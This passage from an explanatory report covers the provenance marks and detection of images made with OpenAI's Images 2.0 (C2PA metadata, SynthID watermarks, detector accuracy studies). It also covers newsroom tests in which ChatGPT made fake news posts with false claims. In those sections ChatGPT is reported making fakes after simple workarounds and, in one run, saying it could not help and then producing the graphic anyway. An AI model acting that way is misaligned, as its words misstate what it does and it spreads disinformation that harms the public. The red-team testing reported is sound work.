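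Deepfakes are also harder to block than gore, which is visible in the image. A picture of a minister at a lectern can deceive people or not, depending on the caption and who posts it, but OpenAI's checks run before the image is captioned or posted. Provenance information, which shows where an image came from, can still help after the image has left ChatGPT.

### Signed metadata and an invisible watermark

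The first of OpenAI's two provenance tools is C2PA, an open standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. OpenAI attaches a record to each image file that can state who issued it, which model made the image and when. It signs the record with a secret key, and software can use a matching public key to confirm that OpenAI issued the record and that nobody has changed the signed parts. But the record is metadata stored alongside the picture, so it is lost if a website saves a new copy without it.

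Even a record that survives can confuse people. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) found that one checking program could accept an image that another rejected, and that users could get conflicting answers about whether AI had made it. The standard also lets producers leave some data outside the signature. For example, someone could change the location in a Google Pixel photograph without invalidating the signature. OpenAI's files may not have this weakness, but a valid signature authenticates only the data it covers.

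The second tool is an invisible watermark. The system changes the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice, and a detector looks for the resulting pattern. A watermark can survive copying that discards metadata, but it usually carries less information.

In April, OpenAI called its watermark "imperceptible, robust, and content-specific" without naming the technology. "Content-specific" probably means that the pattern depends on the image, which would make it harder to copy onto another image. OpenAI said it had internal tools to help assess whether its products had made an image. It didn't say how often these tools miss an OpenAI image or wrongly flag someone else's, so there was no published evidence that the watermark was robust.

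### The move to SynthID

On 19 May 2026, four weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was adding SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to images made through ChatGPT, Codex and its developer API (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). OpenAI also previewed a public tool that checks uploaded images for both SynthID and C2PA. On 31 July it extended the watermark and the checker to audio, and let developers build the check into their own software.

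The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* pointed out that the measures cover only OpenAI's own products. A forger can use another company's generator, and the checker won't recognize the result.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, warns against reading too much into a negative result, because the image may have lost its marks or may come from an older OpenAI model or another company. OpenAI describes the marks as signs that its tools processed a file, so a positive result may not distinguish an invented scene from a real photograph that someone asked ChatGPT to brighten.

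Neither mark can show whether the event in a picture happened. Wu and colleagues warn that accurate details found through web search, such as a real street sign, can make an invented scene more believable. They also warn against treating several matching images as independent evidence, because a generator can produce them all from the same reference picture. Both warnings apply to thinking mode, which can search the web and produce a series of images.

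### What happened to the marks on X

For *GPT-Image-2 in the Wild* (2026), Zewde, Ren and colleagues, including researchers at the detection company Scam.AI, collected 27,662 records of images posted on X in the six days from the launch. They kept 10,217 images, relying on the post's text or X's "Made with AI" label to link each one to the model. GPT-Image-2 is the API name for Images 2.0, but the collection doesn't separate images made in ChatGPT from those made through the API. X had stripped the C2PA record from every image.

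SynthID did better, though not at first. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran OpenAI's public checker on 200 GPT-Image-2 images from X and 200 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. The checker found SynthID in 36 of the AI images and none of the photographs.

The posting dates explain much of the low detection rate. The checker found no watermarks in the 145 images posted from 21 to 24 April, but found them in 36 of the 55 posted from 25 to 28 April. Ali concludes that images with SynthID watermarks began to appear on 25 April, almost a month before the announcement.

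The card already described an invisible watermark on 21 April. OpenAI may have launched with a different watermark that the public checker doesn't read, or it may have described a feature it switched on a few days later. Either way, many of the earliest images probably have no mark that the public can check once the metadata is gone. Posting in the Zewde collection peaked on 22 April, three days before Ali's first detection.

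The figure of 36 out of 55 (65%) may understate the watermark's survival rate, because some of the other 19 images may date from before 25 April and a few may come from another model. Real photographs produced no false alarms in 200 tries, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.8%, or 18,000 in every million photographs.

### Spotting images without a mark

If an image has no readable mark, people can examine it themselves or use a detector that looks for other signs of AI generation. On Ali's full set of 4,000 images, three open-source detectors found between 7.5% and 85% of the AI images. The one that found the most also flagged 16.8% of the real photographs. A commercial detector from Hive found 84% of the AI images in the smaller set of 400 and flagged no real photographs.

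Ali got better results by combining the four detectors with SynthID. Labeling an image as AI-generated when at least two of the five methods flagged it caught 91.5% of the AI images and mislabeled 2% of the photographs. This could still mislead a newsroom that receives few fakes, because if one picture in 100 were AI-generated, about two-thirds of the pictures labeled as AI-generated would be real.

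Generated documents seem to be harder to detect. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 real document images and 1,000 generated by GPT-Image-2, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Nine of the 12 accuracy figures fell between 47% and 51.3%, and the highest was 83.9%.

People did no better in a study of more than 3,000 forged receipts and business forms. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, they identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time, and two leading forensic tools did only slightly better. The researchers had used GPT-Image-2 to forge details such as totals and dates, and OpenAI's checks evidently didn't stop them. Both document studies use the model's API name, which suggests the researchers worked through the API. The April card doesn't mention the API, so it's unclear whether OpenAI's safety figures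 apply there.

Better detectors may close some of the gap. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports that a new detector was 95.77% accurate on GPT-Image-2 images. That figure comes from the detector's own developers, but it suggests that the images contain traces a program can learn to find.

### Fake news posts

In August 2026 the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI to make posts that looked like they came from real news outlets and carried one of eight false claims, such as that the German chancellor had resigned. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* reports that ChatGPT made most of the fakes immediately and the rest after simple workarounds. Its fakes were also the most convincing. Notebookcheck doesn't name the image model, but it was probably Images 2.0, since Images 2.5 came out a month later.

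In one run, ChatGPT wrote that it couldn't help make such a graphic and then produced it anyway. The chat model's refusal seems not to have blocked the image tool in that case. Copilot was the only chatbot that put a visible AI label on its images. OpenAI's two marks are invisible, so they don't alert someone who scrolls past a fake post without checking it.

ChatGPT copied the German outlets Tagesschau, Bild and CORRECTIV, but not the New York Times or the BBC. OpenAI didn't answer CORRECTIV's question about the difference. A spokesperson said the company keeps improving its safeguards and that deception is against its policies.

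A Swiss test suggests that the protection of foreign brands was also unreliable. Watson's *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT* reports that CORRECTIV.Schweiz got ChatGPT to make fake posts in the style of four Swiss outlets. ChatGPT first refused to imitate the New York Times, but later made a post with the newspaper's logo claiming that Russia had declared war on Switzerland. For some false claims about Covid vaccines, it added an unrequested note that the post was fictional. Florian Tramér, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, told the reporters that news organisations are fairly helpless once such images spread, because getting them deleted takes time.

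These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 99% safe outcomes, but both could be right. Fake news posts may have been only a small part of the test prompts, and OpenAI's grader may have counted many of them as safe. To recognize the fake about the chancellor, a checker has to know that he hasn't resigned, which it can't learn from the image alone. CORRECTIV tried only eight claims and cautions that other prompts or outlets could give different results.

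Some of the fakes appeared only after further requests. Wu and colleagues recommend testing whole editing conversations, because a system may refuse a request and then accept a revised version. OpenAI describes its April test as a set of prompts and doesn't mention conversations.

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, tested whether six image systems would make election fakes. Wannenmacher (2026) reports in *KI-Modelle widersprechen Wahlmythen* that all six produced some convincing ones. A system could refuse a request in its fast mode but make a similar picture in a creative or thinking mode. Wannenmacher doesn't name the systems, so ChatGPT may not be among them. But OpenAI's overall results for its two modes are nearly identical, and they could hide the same problem with election images.

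Separately, OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that it now stylizes certain election images that users request, presumably so that viewers won't mistake them for photographs.

None of these tests covers sexual deepfakes, a known danger in comparable products. Wu and colleagues note that in 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found consent violations in sexualized deepfakes made with xAI's Grok.

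### The reception

Launch coverage dealt mostly with features. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) presented the model as part of an effort to win over professionals. Business Standard summarised OpenAI's safety tests, and The Next Web noted the risk of deepfakes and scams.

Later critics focused on the product. CORRECTIV tested what images ChatGPT would make, while Ali and the Zewde team studied images that people had already posted. None of them tried to check the card's catch rates or its decision on biology. It is unclear how safety researchers and policy groups judged the card itself.
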